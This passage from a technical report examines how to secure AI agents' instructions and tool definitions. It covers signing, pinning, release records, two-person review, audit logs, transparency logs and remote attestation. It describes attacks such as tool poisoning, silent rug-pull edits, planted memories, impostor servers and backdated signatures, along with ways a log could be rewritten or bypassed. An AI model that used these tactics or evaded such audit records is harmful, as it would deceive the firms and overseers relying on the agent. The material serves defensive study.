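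The host must not let the party it is checking decide how the check is done. Assay's draft allows a definition to carry its own public key for testing, but forbids hosts from trusting the definition on the basis of that key alone. MCPS has a similar rule about where to look up revoked keys. A2A clients need the same care because a signed card can include the web address of the key that verifies it, as in Ghumare's example. A client that fetched whatever key the card pointed to would accept an attacker's card signed with the attacker's key.

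When a central authority confirms identities, someone must still decide which authorities to trust. At the second-lowest of the five trust levels in MCPS, any authority is acceptable, and anyone may set one up. The third level requires an authority that the host already trusts. Signed tool definitions are required only from the fourth level up.

### When someone steals a key

If a signing key is stolen, its owner has to revoke it by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. With ETDI's OAuth design, the identity provider can cancel the tool's credentials. In MCPS, an authority publishes a signed list of revoked passports, which hosts refresh every five minutes by default.

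Only the highest MCPS trust level requires hosts to check that list. At lower levels, hosts skip the check by default, so a stolen key keeps working until its passport expires. The sample passport in the draft lasts six months.

At the highest level, a host must reject the passport if it cannot reach the revocation service and has no recent copy of the service's answer. This rule prevents an attacker from blocking the service to keep using a stolen key. However, if the service went down for an hour, the email assistant would lose its mail tool for most of that hour.

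After revoking a key, the firm must also decide whether to trust its older signatures. Suppose the supplier signed `send_mail` in March and a thief stole the key on 1 June. The firm would like to keep trusting anything signed before June. But in both MCPS and Assay's draft, the signature does not cover the recorded signing date, so the thief can sign a harmful definition in July and date it March. The safe response is to reject everything the key ever signed and have the supplier re-sign its own definitions with a new key. An independent record of when each signature first appeared would make this unnecessary.

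Sigstore reduces the problem by replacing long-term keys with logins, but attackers can then target the login. The worm that apparently reached Postman's npm package used stolen publishing credentials, and the tampered Claude Code extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account. An attacker who could also log in as the publisher's signing identity could have produced valid signatures.

### First contact

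When the host first receives the definition of `send_mail`, it has no D1 to compare with. The simplest rule is trust on first use, which means the host accepts the first version and pins it. MCPS works this way. This rule protects the firm against later changes, but if the first version already contains a harmful instruction, the host will pin that instruction too.

Other designs require a person to review or approve the definitions first. Trail of Bits' program blocks every feature of a new server until the user has read its instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions. MCP Hangar rejected automatic pinning as a security risk, so an administrator has to approve each new digest. Either design is better for the property firm, whose manager can read three definitions in a few minutes. A company with hundreds of servers would need a central team to read them, and Trail of Bits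 also recommends such a team where servers change often.

A signature helps a firm check a tool it hasn't used before only if the firm has the supplier's key. If it doesn't already have the key, it has to get it from a reliable source, such as the supplier's contract or official website. The developer of the fake Postmark server could have signed it from the start, and each signature would have been valid for the developer's own key. Users would have discovered the fraud only by comparing that key with one from Postmark.

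The host must also attach the pin to the right server. Each MCP server supplies its own name, so two servers can use the same one. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, an impostor copied the name and definition of an approved server. A host that filed its pins under the server's stated name accepted the impostor, but one that filed them under the command in its own settings did not.

### Signing against the four properties

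The first section distinguished four things a firm may want to know about a text. Signing and pinning help with them to very different degrees:

| Property | What signing and pinning show |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes, for the fields that the digest or signature covers |
| Attributable | Which key signed it, and so probably which person or company |
| Authorised | Only if the host has rules about which key may sign which part |
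| Harmless | Nothing |

Sharif says that a malicious operator can sign a poisoned definition, and that hosts should not take a valid signature as evidence of safety. A signature may even make things worse if an approval window displays it as a green tick and Helen takes the tick to mean the tool is safe.

Signing a tool's definition also gives little assurance about the code behind it. Bhatt and colleagues try to address this by including a digest of the tool's API contract, the formal description of what requests it accepts. Checking the digest would reveal a new field or a new type of answer, but it would miss the paper's own example, a wallpaper tool whose owner quietly makes it search the user's documents, if the tool kept accepting the same requests. A firm can also pin the code if it runs on the firm's own computer. Docker (2025), for instance, ties each MCP server that it builds to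 one exact version of the source code. If the code runs on the supplier's computer, the firm cannot hash it because the firm receives only the answers. Repeated test inputs can give partial evidence, as in ProbeID.

A signature does not show that the signer was honest, so signing would probably not have stopped the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt.

Earlier cases show how much depends on what the host requires:

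| Case | Would a signature or pin have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| An outsider could have rewritten the prompts in McKinsey's database | Yes, if Lilli refused unsigned prompts and the key was not in the database |
| postmark-mcp began to copy emails | A pin on the definition would not; a pin on an earlier version of the package would |
| An AGENTS.md file appeared in a Downloads folder | Yes, if the agent accepted only files signed with a trusted key, which would also block most ordinary projects |
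| A fraudster's email puts a false address in memory | No, because the assistant writes the entry itself and the host would sign it |

### Why sign a text that may be harmful?

A sceptic could conclude that signing adds administrative work without making agents safer, because the worst attacks on definitions work through the meaning of the text, and a dishonest supplier can sign anything. On this view, the effort would be better spent scanning the text or limiting what the agent may do.

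Much of this is right, and a firm that had to choose should probably have the host confirm outgoing email before adding signatures. But signing makes the other defences more useful. A review of `send_mail` applies only to the text the reviewer read, and the host can use D1 to make sure the model gets exactly that text. Reviewers can also share their work. If one company finds a harmful instruction in the definition with digest D2, it can publish D2, and any other host can block that exact text without reading it.

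Signatures also make dishonesty riskier. If a supplier signs a harmful definition, its customers can keep the signed copy as evidence, and the supplier cannot plausibly say that someone altered it on the way. The supplier could still claim that someone stole its key, but it would then have to revoke the key and explain the theft. This proof requires a key that only the signer holds. In Microsoft's specification, the sender signs messages with a secret it shares with the receiver. The receiver can detect tampering but cannot prove to an outsider that the sender signed a message, since the receiver could have produced the same signature. Keeping signed messages as evidence also reduces privacy. Sharif warns that logs of them may have legal consequences and advises operators to decide in advance how long to keep them.

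Pinning helps most clearly with rollback. After a bad change to the email assistant's base prompt, the developer can tell all 400 firms to accept only the earlier digest, and each host can confirm that it has restored exactly that text. Without digests, the developer would depend on someone finding the right old copy, under the same time pressure that xAI faced in July 2025. Rollback does not undo the emails the assistant has already sent or the memories it has already written.

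## Reviewing and versioning changes, and who is responsible

Signatures and digests let a host recognise an approved text, but someone still has to decide which texts to approve. At the property firm, the developer edits the base prompt, the supplier rewrites `send_mail`, the AI company replaces the model and the manager adds a line to OFFICE.md. Each may check their own edit carefully without anyone checking the combination that reaches the model.

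### One version number for the whole agent

A versioned release is a numbered record of the exact version of every part of the agent. A change to any part creates a new release, which someone can review, test and reverse as a unit. Suppose the email assistant is on release 14:

| Part | What release 14 records | An edit that would create release 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company's name for one dated version | The company retires that version |
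| System prompt | Digest of the assembled text | The developer deletes a sentence |
| Tool definitions | Digest of the whole manifest | The supplier adds a `bcc` field to `send_mail` |
| Instruction file | Digest of OFFICE.md | The manager adds a house rule |
| Settings | Digest of the settings file | Someone switches on a fourth tool |
| Memory policy | Digest of the rules on who can add entries, which need approval and when they expire | The firm keeps entries for 90 days instead of 30 |

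The host can combine D, the digest of the texts and settings from the previous section, with the two other parts,

R = H(D, model version, D_memory policy),

and refuse to start unless R belongs to an approved release. The record covers the rules for memory but not the entries. A test with an empty memory therefore says little about an assistant with six months of notes. The developer should test with a realistic copy of the memory and save that copy with the results.

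The model's name may not identify its weights. Eight of the 18 model names that Shaikh and Montaruli used in their attack tests had no dated version, so the provider could update the model without changing the name. The record also cannot include text that a provider adds where the customer can't see it, as OpenAI appeared to do with the date.

To reverse a change, the host should restore all the parts together. If the developer restored only last month's prompt, it would run with this month's tool definitions, a combination that perhaps nobody has tested. Sometimes a full rollback is impossible because the supplier's server no longer accepts calls in the old format.

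Each of the developer's 400 customer firms has a release that combines the developer's base prompt with the firm's own files, so one new base prompt creates 400 new releases. The developer can test the prompt with a few sample versions of OFFICE.md, but only the property firm can test it with its own version.

### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and their dependencies. Companies use it to quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Newer forms for AI also list models, datasets, prompts and settings, so a release record is a simple bill of materials.

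A digest shows that `send_mail` has changed but not whether the change matters. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, propose a "semantic" bill of materials that also describes what each tool can do. It records which tools read private data, which send data out, which inputs are risky, and what checks and logs the server has. If the supplier added a `bcc` field, the record would show a new free-text destination on a tool that sends data out, so a reviewer would know to look at it closely.

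Hao and Tan tested the idea on three servers, for email, documents and cryptocurrency. Each had a version with deliberate flaws and a hardened version. An automatic checker looked for four kinds of flaw: instructions in tool descriptions, unrestricted destinations, missing logs and missing checks on risky inputs. It found nothing when given only a list of components or only the input schemas. It found all 12 flaws when given the semantic record, but it also raised a false alarm in 9 of the 12 cases that had no flaw.

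This gives the semantic checker an F1 score of 0.727, where F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were right. That is only slightly better than the 0.667 a checker would score by raising an alarm in all 24 cases.

The number of findings fell from 27 to 16 after hardening. A separate check of the servers' code found 29 problems before hardening and none after it, so many of the remaining 16 may be false alarms. Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score,

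residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage),

where exposure measures how much sensitive functionality the server offers and control coverage is the share of it that has safeguards. The email server kept the same functions, so its exposure stayed at 14. Its coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.70, and its residual risk fell from 10.5 to 4.2. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the number is most useful for comparing one version of a server with the next. If the mail supplier's score jumped after an update, the firm would have a reason to ask why.

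### How often server records change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how quickly a review goes out of date by comparing 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry taken from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that period. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of server records had changed in some way, and 3.3 percent had a new description.

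The daily rate would suggest much faster change. On a typical day, 1.465 percent of records changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that changed within 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8 percent,

three times the measured figure. The calculation fails because the same servers change again and again. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the busiest 5 percent produced 61 percent of all changes.

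In Bharti's test, a company that rechecked only the servers that change most would have missed most of the servers whose descriptions later changed. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes. Rechecking the top 5 percent would have caught only about 20 percent of the later changers that were in the registry at the time of the ranking. It would have caught about 10 percent of all later changers, because roughly half of them joined the registry after the ranking.

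Past changes help predict future ones. Among servers present throughout the study, 13.8 percent of those whose description changed in the first half changed it again in the second, compared with 2.8 percent of the rest. But only about 5 percent of servers had an earlier description change. Out of 1,000 servers, about 7 of the 50 with an earlier change would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change for the first time, so servers with an earlier change would account for only about a fifth of the total.

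Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes, which catches changes on any known server, whatever its history. Bharti also recommends rechecking the whole collection at regular intervals to catch new servers and anything the digest check missed.

Bharti's own scanner shows how such a check can miss things. Of its 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the scanner had judged a copy that was already outdated. Expiry dates alone would have caught only the 13 of these 747 verdicts that had expired.

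### What this means for 200 servers

During the last 30 days of the study, the registry had 2.04 description changes per 1,000 entries a day. For a company that uses 200 servers, this comes to

200 × (2.04 / 1,000) × 30 = about 12 changes a month.

One person could review that many. A monthly sweep would add 200 checks, or about seven a day, and most of them would have to be automatic. The earlier estimate of 370 alerts in eleven months was higher because it counted every kind of change and used only servers that had published more than one version.

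Neither figure measures how often the text that reaches the model changes. Bharti studied the registry's descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters, not the live tool definitions that servers send to agents. Developers often change those definitions too, as Liu and colleagues found, so the real workload could be much larger. Bharti also runs a commercial scanner and benefits if companies check more often, but the published data and code let others verify most of the figures.

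### Which changes need new safety tests

Testing a change can reveal effects on the agent's behaviour that a review of the text misses, since even a sensible edit can have bad effects. In Hao and Tan's document workflow, attacks succeeded in 8.3 percent of runs before hardening and 25 percent after it. If each figure comes from 36 runs, successes rose from three to nine, which could be chance. The tests also used older OpenAI models. Still, a developer who relied on the code check would have missed the rise, because the check found no remaining problems.

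Testing every edit thoroughly can be expensive. If a company makes 12 changes a month and tests each with 1,000 runs, it needs 12,000 runs a month. At hypothetical prices of 10 cents per run for a short email task and $5 for a long coding task, those runs would cost $1,200 for the email task or $60,000 for the coding task. Someone also has to examine the failures.

Smaller tests are cheaper but miss more. Suppose an edit causes the assistant to send email without asking in 1 percent of requests. The formula used for ProbeID's random probes gives a test of 100 runs a 63 percent chance of catching this at least once, and a test of 1,000 runs a chance of more than 99.9 percent. A short test is therefore enough for an edit that is unlikely to do much harm, but not for one that affects whether the assistant asks before sending email.

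The size of an edit is a poor guide to which test it needs. The author's description is no better, since someone who wants to hide a harmful edit will call it a spelling correction. It is safer to decide by which part changed:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full test, since any behaviour may have changed |
| System prompt or instruction file | Full test of the actions that could do serious harm, short test of the rest |
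| New tool, new destination field or weaker approval setting | Full test, including attacks |
| Other wording in a tool definition | Short test, including the other tools, since the model reads all definitions together |
| Looser memory policy | A test over several sessions with planted entries |
| Icon or another field that never reaches the model | Review only |
| No recorded change | A full test every few months |

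The last row is there because memory builds up and a server's code can change while R stays the same. It checks behaviour the way Bharti's sweep checks text.

A company can also save money by putting the month's 12 edits into one release and testing them together. If the test fails, the company can undo half of the edits, test again and keep halving, which finds a single faulty edit in about four more tests. Testing edits together saves less when several of them cause the failure only in combination, as the three instructions in Grok's prompt did in July 2025. Urgent fixes cannot wait for the end of the month.

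### Two people for each release

A host can enforce two-person approval by accepting a release only if two authorised people other than its author have signed R. Write m for the chance that the first reviewer misses a harmful edit and k for the chance that the second misses it too, given that the first did. The edit gets through with probability

m × k.

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of harmful edits (an invented rate) and work independently, 9 percent of those edits get through. If the second reviewer signs whatever the first has signed, 30 percent get through, the same as with one reviewer. A rule requiring two reviewers would still have made a difference at xAI. By the company's account, an employee added a line to Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone for confirmation. Under the rule, the employee would have had to show the line to two colleagues first.

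To keep k low, the two reviewers should reach their verdicts before seeing each other's. One could also read the changed text and the other the test results, because a line that looks harmless to a reader may still cause a strange answer in a test.

At the property firm, the manager and Helen may be the only people available to review changes, and if both had to approve every small edit, they would soon start signing carelessly. The firm could require both approvals only for changes that need a full test. It could also let one person restore the previous release, since two people have already approved it, which would save time in an emergency like xAI's in July 2025. The host should still reject any release the firm has withdrawn as unsafe, or a dishonest employee could use this shortcut to bring it back.

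### Five reports and five rejections

The property firm did not write the software that fetches the tool definitions, so it may expect someone else to check them. Shaikh and Montaruli found out what several makers of that software think when they sent five security reports to four organisations. All five were rejected:

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
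| Maintainers of the MCP software toolkit (SDK) | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls; a change notice that the attacker controls gives no protection |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and is the wrong place to validate it |
| LangChain | The library does not check inputs to MCP tools against their schemas | The software works as intended |
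| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | This is trusted configuration, and users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

Shaikh and Montaruli quote only parts of the replies, so the organisations may have given further reasons. deepset also promised to explain the risk better in its documentation.

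Several of these reasons are good. The toolkit's maintainers point out that a dishonest server can fail to announce a change. A library that rewrote or dropped descriptions could break honest tools, and Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner raised some false alarms. A firm that connects a server has also chosen to trust the server's supplier.

The replies are weaker on changes made after approval. Microsoft's assumption that the server is trusted does not help when a trusted server becomes malicious. Reviewing tool calls, as the toolkit's maintainers recommend, would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the calls looked the same as before. LangChain's principle of passing things on unchanged doesn't justify skipping the schema check, which would only enforce the format the server specified.

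Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer takes responsibility for agent security. This goes a little too far, since in the replies responsibility does fall to either the host's developer or the firm that chose the server. But both may lack the means to do the job. None of the frameworks in the study could compare a tool's description with the previous one or restrict an agent to an approved list of descriptions. Comparing descriptions would add very little overhead, because these frameworks fetch the tool list at most once per session.

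A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party can see and control. The framework's makers can build the comparison once for everyone. The host's developer can switch it on and block changed tools by default. Only the firm can decide whether a new definition suits its business, and only the supplier can give advance notice of a change.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (*MCP-DPT*, 2026) apply a similar principle to the whole of MCP. For each kind of attack, they name the earliest layer with enough authority and information to prevent it, and a second layer to contain the damage if the first fails. They find that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in hosts, network connections and the supply chain. They assigned the layers by judgement and did not test which placement works best.

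### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that even where users must approve a server, its owner can often change what the server does later without asking users again, and that users often never find out.

The agency advises organisations that use MCP to:

- keep an inventory of every agent and tool, with versions and known problems;
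- look for servers that are running outside approved change control;
- extend MCP messages with signatures and expiry times;
- log each tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.

The inventory is close to the release record described above, although the NSA does not ask for one number covering the whole agent. Signed messages would not reveal a change that the supplier made itself. The advice is voluntary and mostly addressed to the organisations that run MCP and the developers who build on it, so much of the work again falls to the property firm and its developer.

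OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes tool poisoning in its top ten for MCP. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that exposed passwords and access tokens rank first. The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, both give reviewers a common vocabulary and a list of things to test, but neither requires anyone to run the tests.

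According to Dhamsania, Microsoft's guidance for its Azure cloud service recommends a registry that pins tool definitions and raises an alarm when they change. This fits the company's reply about AutoGen, because the guidance places the check in front of the servers and outside the framework. A customer who read only the AutoGen documentation might not realise the check was needed.

### When an edit counts as a new product

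The EU's AI Act creates legal duties mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as ones that screen job applicants. Amendments that delay the main high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2028.

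The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. It gives the provider, usually the company that develops the system, several duties that bear on changes:

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 15 | Make the system resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses |
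| 17 | Have written procedures for managing modifications and keeping records |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, where the provider controls them |

Article 15 would apply to an outsider who rewrote a system's prompts through a security flaw. It doesn't seem to cover an employee with valid access, so a provider would have to handle changes by insiders under its procedures for modifications. The Act also has a two-person rule, but it applies to biometric identifications, which in most cases two people must confirm before anyone acts on them.

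The most important term is "substantial modification". An edit is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* then requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance.

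It is often unclear which edits meet this definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the supplier's own settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but different people now get interviews. In another version of the example, the supplier replaces the underlying model. Whether that change meets the definition depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates, so a provider can reduce later work by describing expected changes broadly at the start. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

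The definition also applies to only one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward. A routine update to the first could make the second less reliable, although neither has undergone a substantial modification. An agent that relies on several suppliers' tools could have the same problem, and testing the complete release would be more likely to reveal it than testing each part separately.

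The property firm's email assistant is probably not high-risk, but that could change if the manager adds a line to OFFICE.md telling it to rank applicants for a job at the firm. Schnurr explains that a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose AI system becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if it has not modified the model. By the same reasoning, the added line could give the firm a provider's duties from December 2027, so it would be wise to have a second person read that edit.

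For ordinary email, the firm has to rely mainly on its contracts. It could require the mail supplier to give 30 days' notice of any change to a tool definition, and the developer to supply a record and test results for each new base prompt. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but the developer, which buys for 400 firms, probably has it.

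## Auditing which specification was in force

Suppose in June the email assistant sends one of the property firm's invoices to a stranger. The firm knows which release it approved, but not what the model read just before calling `send_mail`. The host may have fetched a new tool list that morning, or retrieved a memory that nobody had tested. An investigator can find out only if the host recorded what the model read at the time.

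### What to record for each action

The host should store a separate digest for each part of the input, because retrieved memories change the complete input almost every time. The table shows what the record might contain in three cases that look the same to the accounts team, because in each one the invoice never arrived.

| Recorded for the call | The tool definition changed | Someone planted a memory | The supplier's server redirected the email |
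|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, OFFICE.md and settings | Match release 14 | Match release 14 | Match release 14 |
| Tool manifest | Differs from release 14 | Matches | Matches |
| Memories retrieved, with sources | Helen's signature | Helen's signature; a new address for invoices, from an email of 3 May | Helen's signature |
| Arguments of the call | Wrong address | Wrong address | Right address |
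| Approval and time | Helen, 14:02 | Helen, 14:02 | Helen, 14:02 |

In the first case, the investigator compares the new manifest with the approved one and finds the altered sentence. In the second, the investigator follows the recorded source to the fraudster's email. In the third, the assistant wrote the correct call, so the firm should question the supplier. With only a log of tool calls, the investigator could separate the third case from the other two but could not distinguish a changed tool from a planted memory.

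A digest shows only that two texts differ, so the host must also keep the texts. One copy of each version is enough, however many actions refer to it.

Many existing logs record less than this. Microsoft's draft gateway specification defines an audit entry as a timestamped record that includes the agent, tool, parameters and outcome, but the definition does not mention the prompt or memories. Shen and colleagues point out that most monitoring systems have no access to tool descriptions.

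Assay's *P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding* (2026) adds a digest of the tool's definition to each decision to allow, deny or ask about a call. Like the MCPS and Microsoft digests described earlier, this digest leaves out the annotations. Other designs should copy Assay's rule that the host may compute the digest only from a definition it received, and otherwise leaves the field empty. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the version of the policy that allowed the call.

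Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested whether fuller records make faults easier to trace. Their software writes an entry whenever text moves between the agent's environment, its input and its memory, or when the agent acts, delegates work or undoes a step. They ran 240 multi-step tasks and deliberately put a fault in half of them, such as a web page with a forged source label or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback. They traced the entries backwards and found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs. They found it in 16.7 percent using a log of tool calls and in 10.8 percent using a standard tracing format.

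The links from each text to its source mattered most. Without them, the share fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields in the record, so real incidents will probably be harder to trace. The large gap between their records and a plain tool log is still believable.

The full text of a request may not include everything that influenced the model. Servers often keep the results of processing earlier text to avoid repeating the work. If the host cancels a step and rolls back the conversation, the stored results from that step can remain. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the request. They recommend recording which stored results the server used, or noting that the provider doesn't reveal this.

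### Stopping someone from rewriting the record

The host should write the record itself, because a model may misreport what it read. The record also has to be somewhere the agent can't edit. Beyond that, the usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the one before:

entry i contains H(entry i − 1).

If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole file could hide the change by recomputing every later entry, so the firm should regularly give the latest digest to someone outside the firm.

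*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes changes to a log of agent actions detectable by publishing one 32-byte value for each batch of entries on a public blockchain. Each entry covers an action from the model's proposal, through policy checks and human approval, to its effects. Recording adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and publishing the values for 100,000 actions costs $2.30. On synthetic workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms.

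Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Publishing on a blockchain is for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a third party to trust. The property firm doesn't need to do this, because it could name a trusted third party in its contract with its mail supplier.

The record may still be incomplete. The recorder protects the entries it receives, but an action that bypasses it leaves no entry, and an intruder who controls the host can add false ones. The firm could catch some missing entries by comparing its record with the supplier's log of calls.

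### What a transparency log proves

The firm's record shows which base prompt its assistant received, but not whether the other 399 firms received the same one. The developer could settle this by adding the digest of every base prompt to a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record. Each firm's host would then refuse any prompt whose digest was not in the log.

The log's operator combines the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing neighbouring digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of N entries, the operator supplies about log₂ N digests, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the root. For a million entries, that is about 20 digests. Removing or altering an old entry would change the root.

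A dishonest operator could still show one log to the property firm and another to everyone else. The usual remedy, described in transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, is for independent witnesses to check that entries have only been added to the log and to countersign its current state. Clients can require those countersignatures. The firm must then trust that the witnesses have not colluded with the operator or lost their keys. Misuse of a witness's key is hard to detect because witnesses keep no history of what they signed.

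A log would also solve the problem of backdated signatures described earlier, since nobody can insert a new entry among the old ones unnoticed. But it doesn't show that a logged prompt is harmless or that the developer's servers use it.

### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation addresses the question of what a distant server is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a program and its memory from the machine's owner. The check has three steps:

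1. As the protected software loads, the hardware measures it, which means computing digests of the firmware and the program.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that never leaves it, along with any extra data the program supplies.
3. The firm checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.

The measurements would not reveal an edited system prompt if the program loads the prompt from a database after it starts. To reveal the edit, the program would have to hash the assembled prompt and include the digest in the extra data. Someone would also have to read the program's code to confirm that it gives the model the same text it hashes.

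The firm must still trust the chip maker. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list vulnerabilities in two of the main technologies in 2026, one in Intel's in February and one in AMD's in April. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that attested training likewise moves trust from the model's developer to the hardware vendor. Flawed software is a separate problem, because attestation shows that the intended software is running, not that it is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors (*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, 2024).

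### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combines attestation with a transparency log in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can read it. Apple also promises to publish the software for researchers to inspect, but this can happen up to 90 days after the log entry, so a device may send requests to servers running a new version before outsiders can examine it.

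In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. For components that could leak user data, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker should not be able to fake it by exploiting a flaw in one vendor's chip. Devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares the servers. For its comparable service, Private AI Compute, Google began with a review by an outside auditor and left deeper independent verification for later.

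Private Cloud Compute shows that attestation can work at very large scale, but it was not designed to record an agent's specification. The device sends the prompt with each request, so the software log doesn't cover it. The servers also delete the user's data after answering and have no general-purpose logging. This protects privacy, but it means an investigator couldn't learn from the server what the model had read. A company that needed both privacy and a record would have to keep the record on its own machines.

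### Attested audits and answers

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to safety tests. The AI company loads its encrypted model into a trusted execution environment, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result in a transparency log. Later, each answer to a user comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

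The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran at 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor ran at 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold with graphics processors that support attestation.

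The result applies only to the specification used in the test, so for the email assistant, the auditor would also have to load the firm's complete specification and include its digest in the signed result.

Other proposals attest to individual answers. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the provider signs a link between the customer's request and the answer, which would reveal tampering on the way. Guan states that this does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, so it would not have settled whether OpenAI was adding a date to customers' requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to let customers check whether a provider used the model and hidden prompt it advertised, without seeing either. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about secret data without revealing the data. It produced no false rejections in tests on the computations of five models. A customer would still need another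 way to learn whether the hidden prompt was acceptable.

### What companies publish

A simpler approach is to publish the prompt, as Anthropic does with dated system prompts for its Claude apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two successive models and found a long new section on song lyrics, which appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic. Anthropic also revises the prompts of older models. The Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists the newer Fable 5.2, so the prompt had changed under the same model name.

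These pages do not contain everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text for current models is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used in chats with web search. Willison also found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that were missing from its published prompt. According to the model's output, these rules came from separate blocks that the app adds for each feature. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's description. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Cowork, where a changed instruction could do more damage than in a chat.

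xAI began publishing its prompts after the May 2025 incident. By November 2025 its repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and even the text that xAI adds to requests from paying developers, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports. But the repository has not always matched the prompts in use. In July 2025, Willison looked for a sentence that xAI had blamed for Grok's extremist posts and could not find it in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically on release. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page from a site that tracks software projects, gives the last update as six months earlier. In July 2026 xAI also released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the prompt templates. Willison (2026) noted that it all arrived as a single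 change, so nobody could see how the prompts had developed.

Most other companies disclosed less. In its July 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In November, it found none for the leading systems of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### The trouble with templates

Some published prompts are templates, with places where software inserts text at run time. Willison found only one such place in the Fable 5.1 prompt, for the current date and time. xAI's files use a template language that also supports conditions, so a paragraph may appear only for some users.

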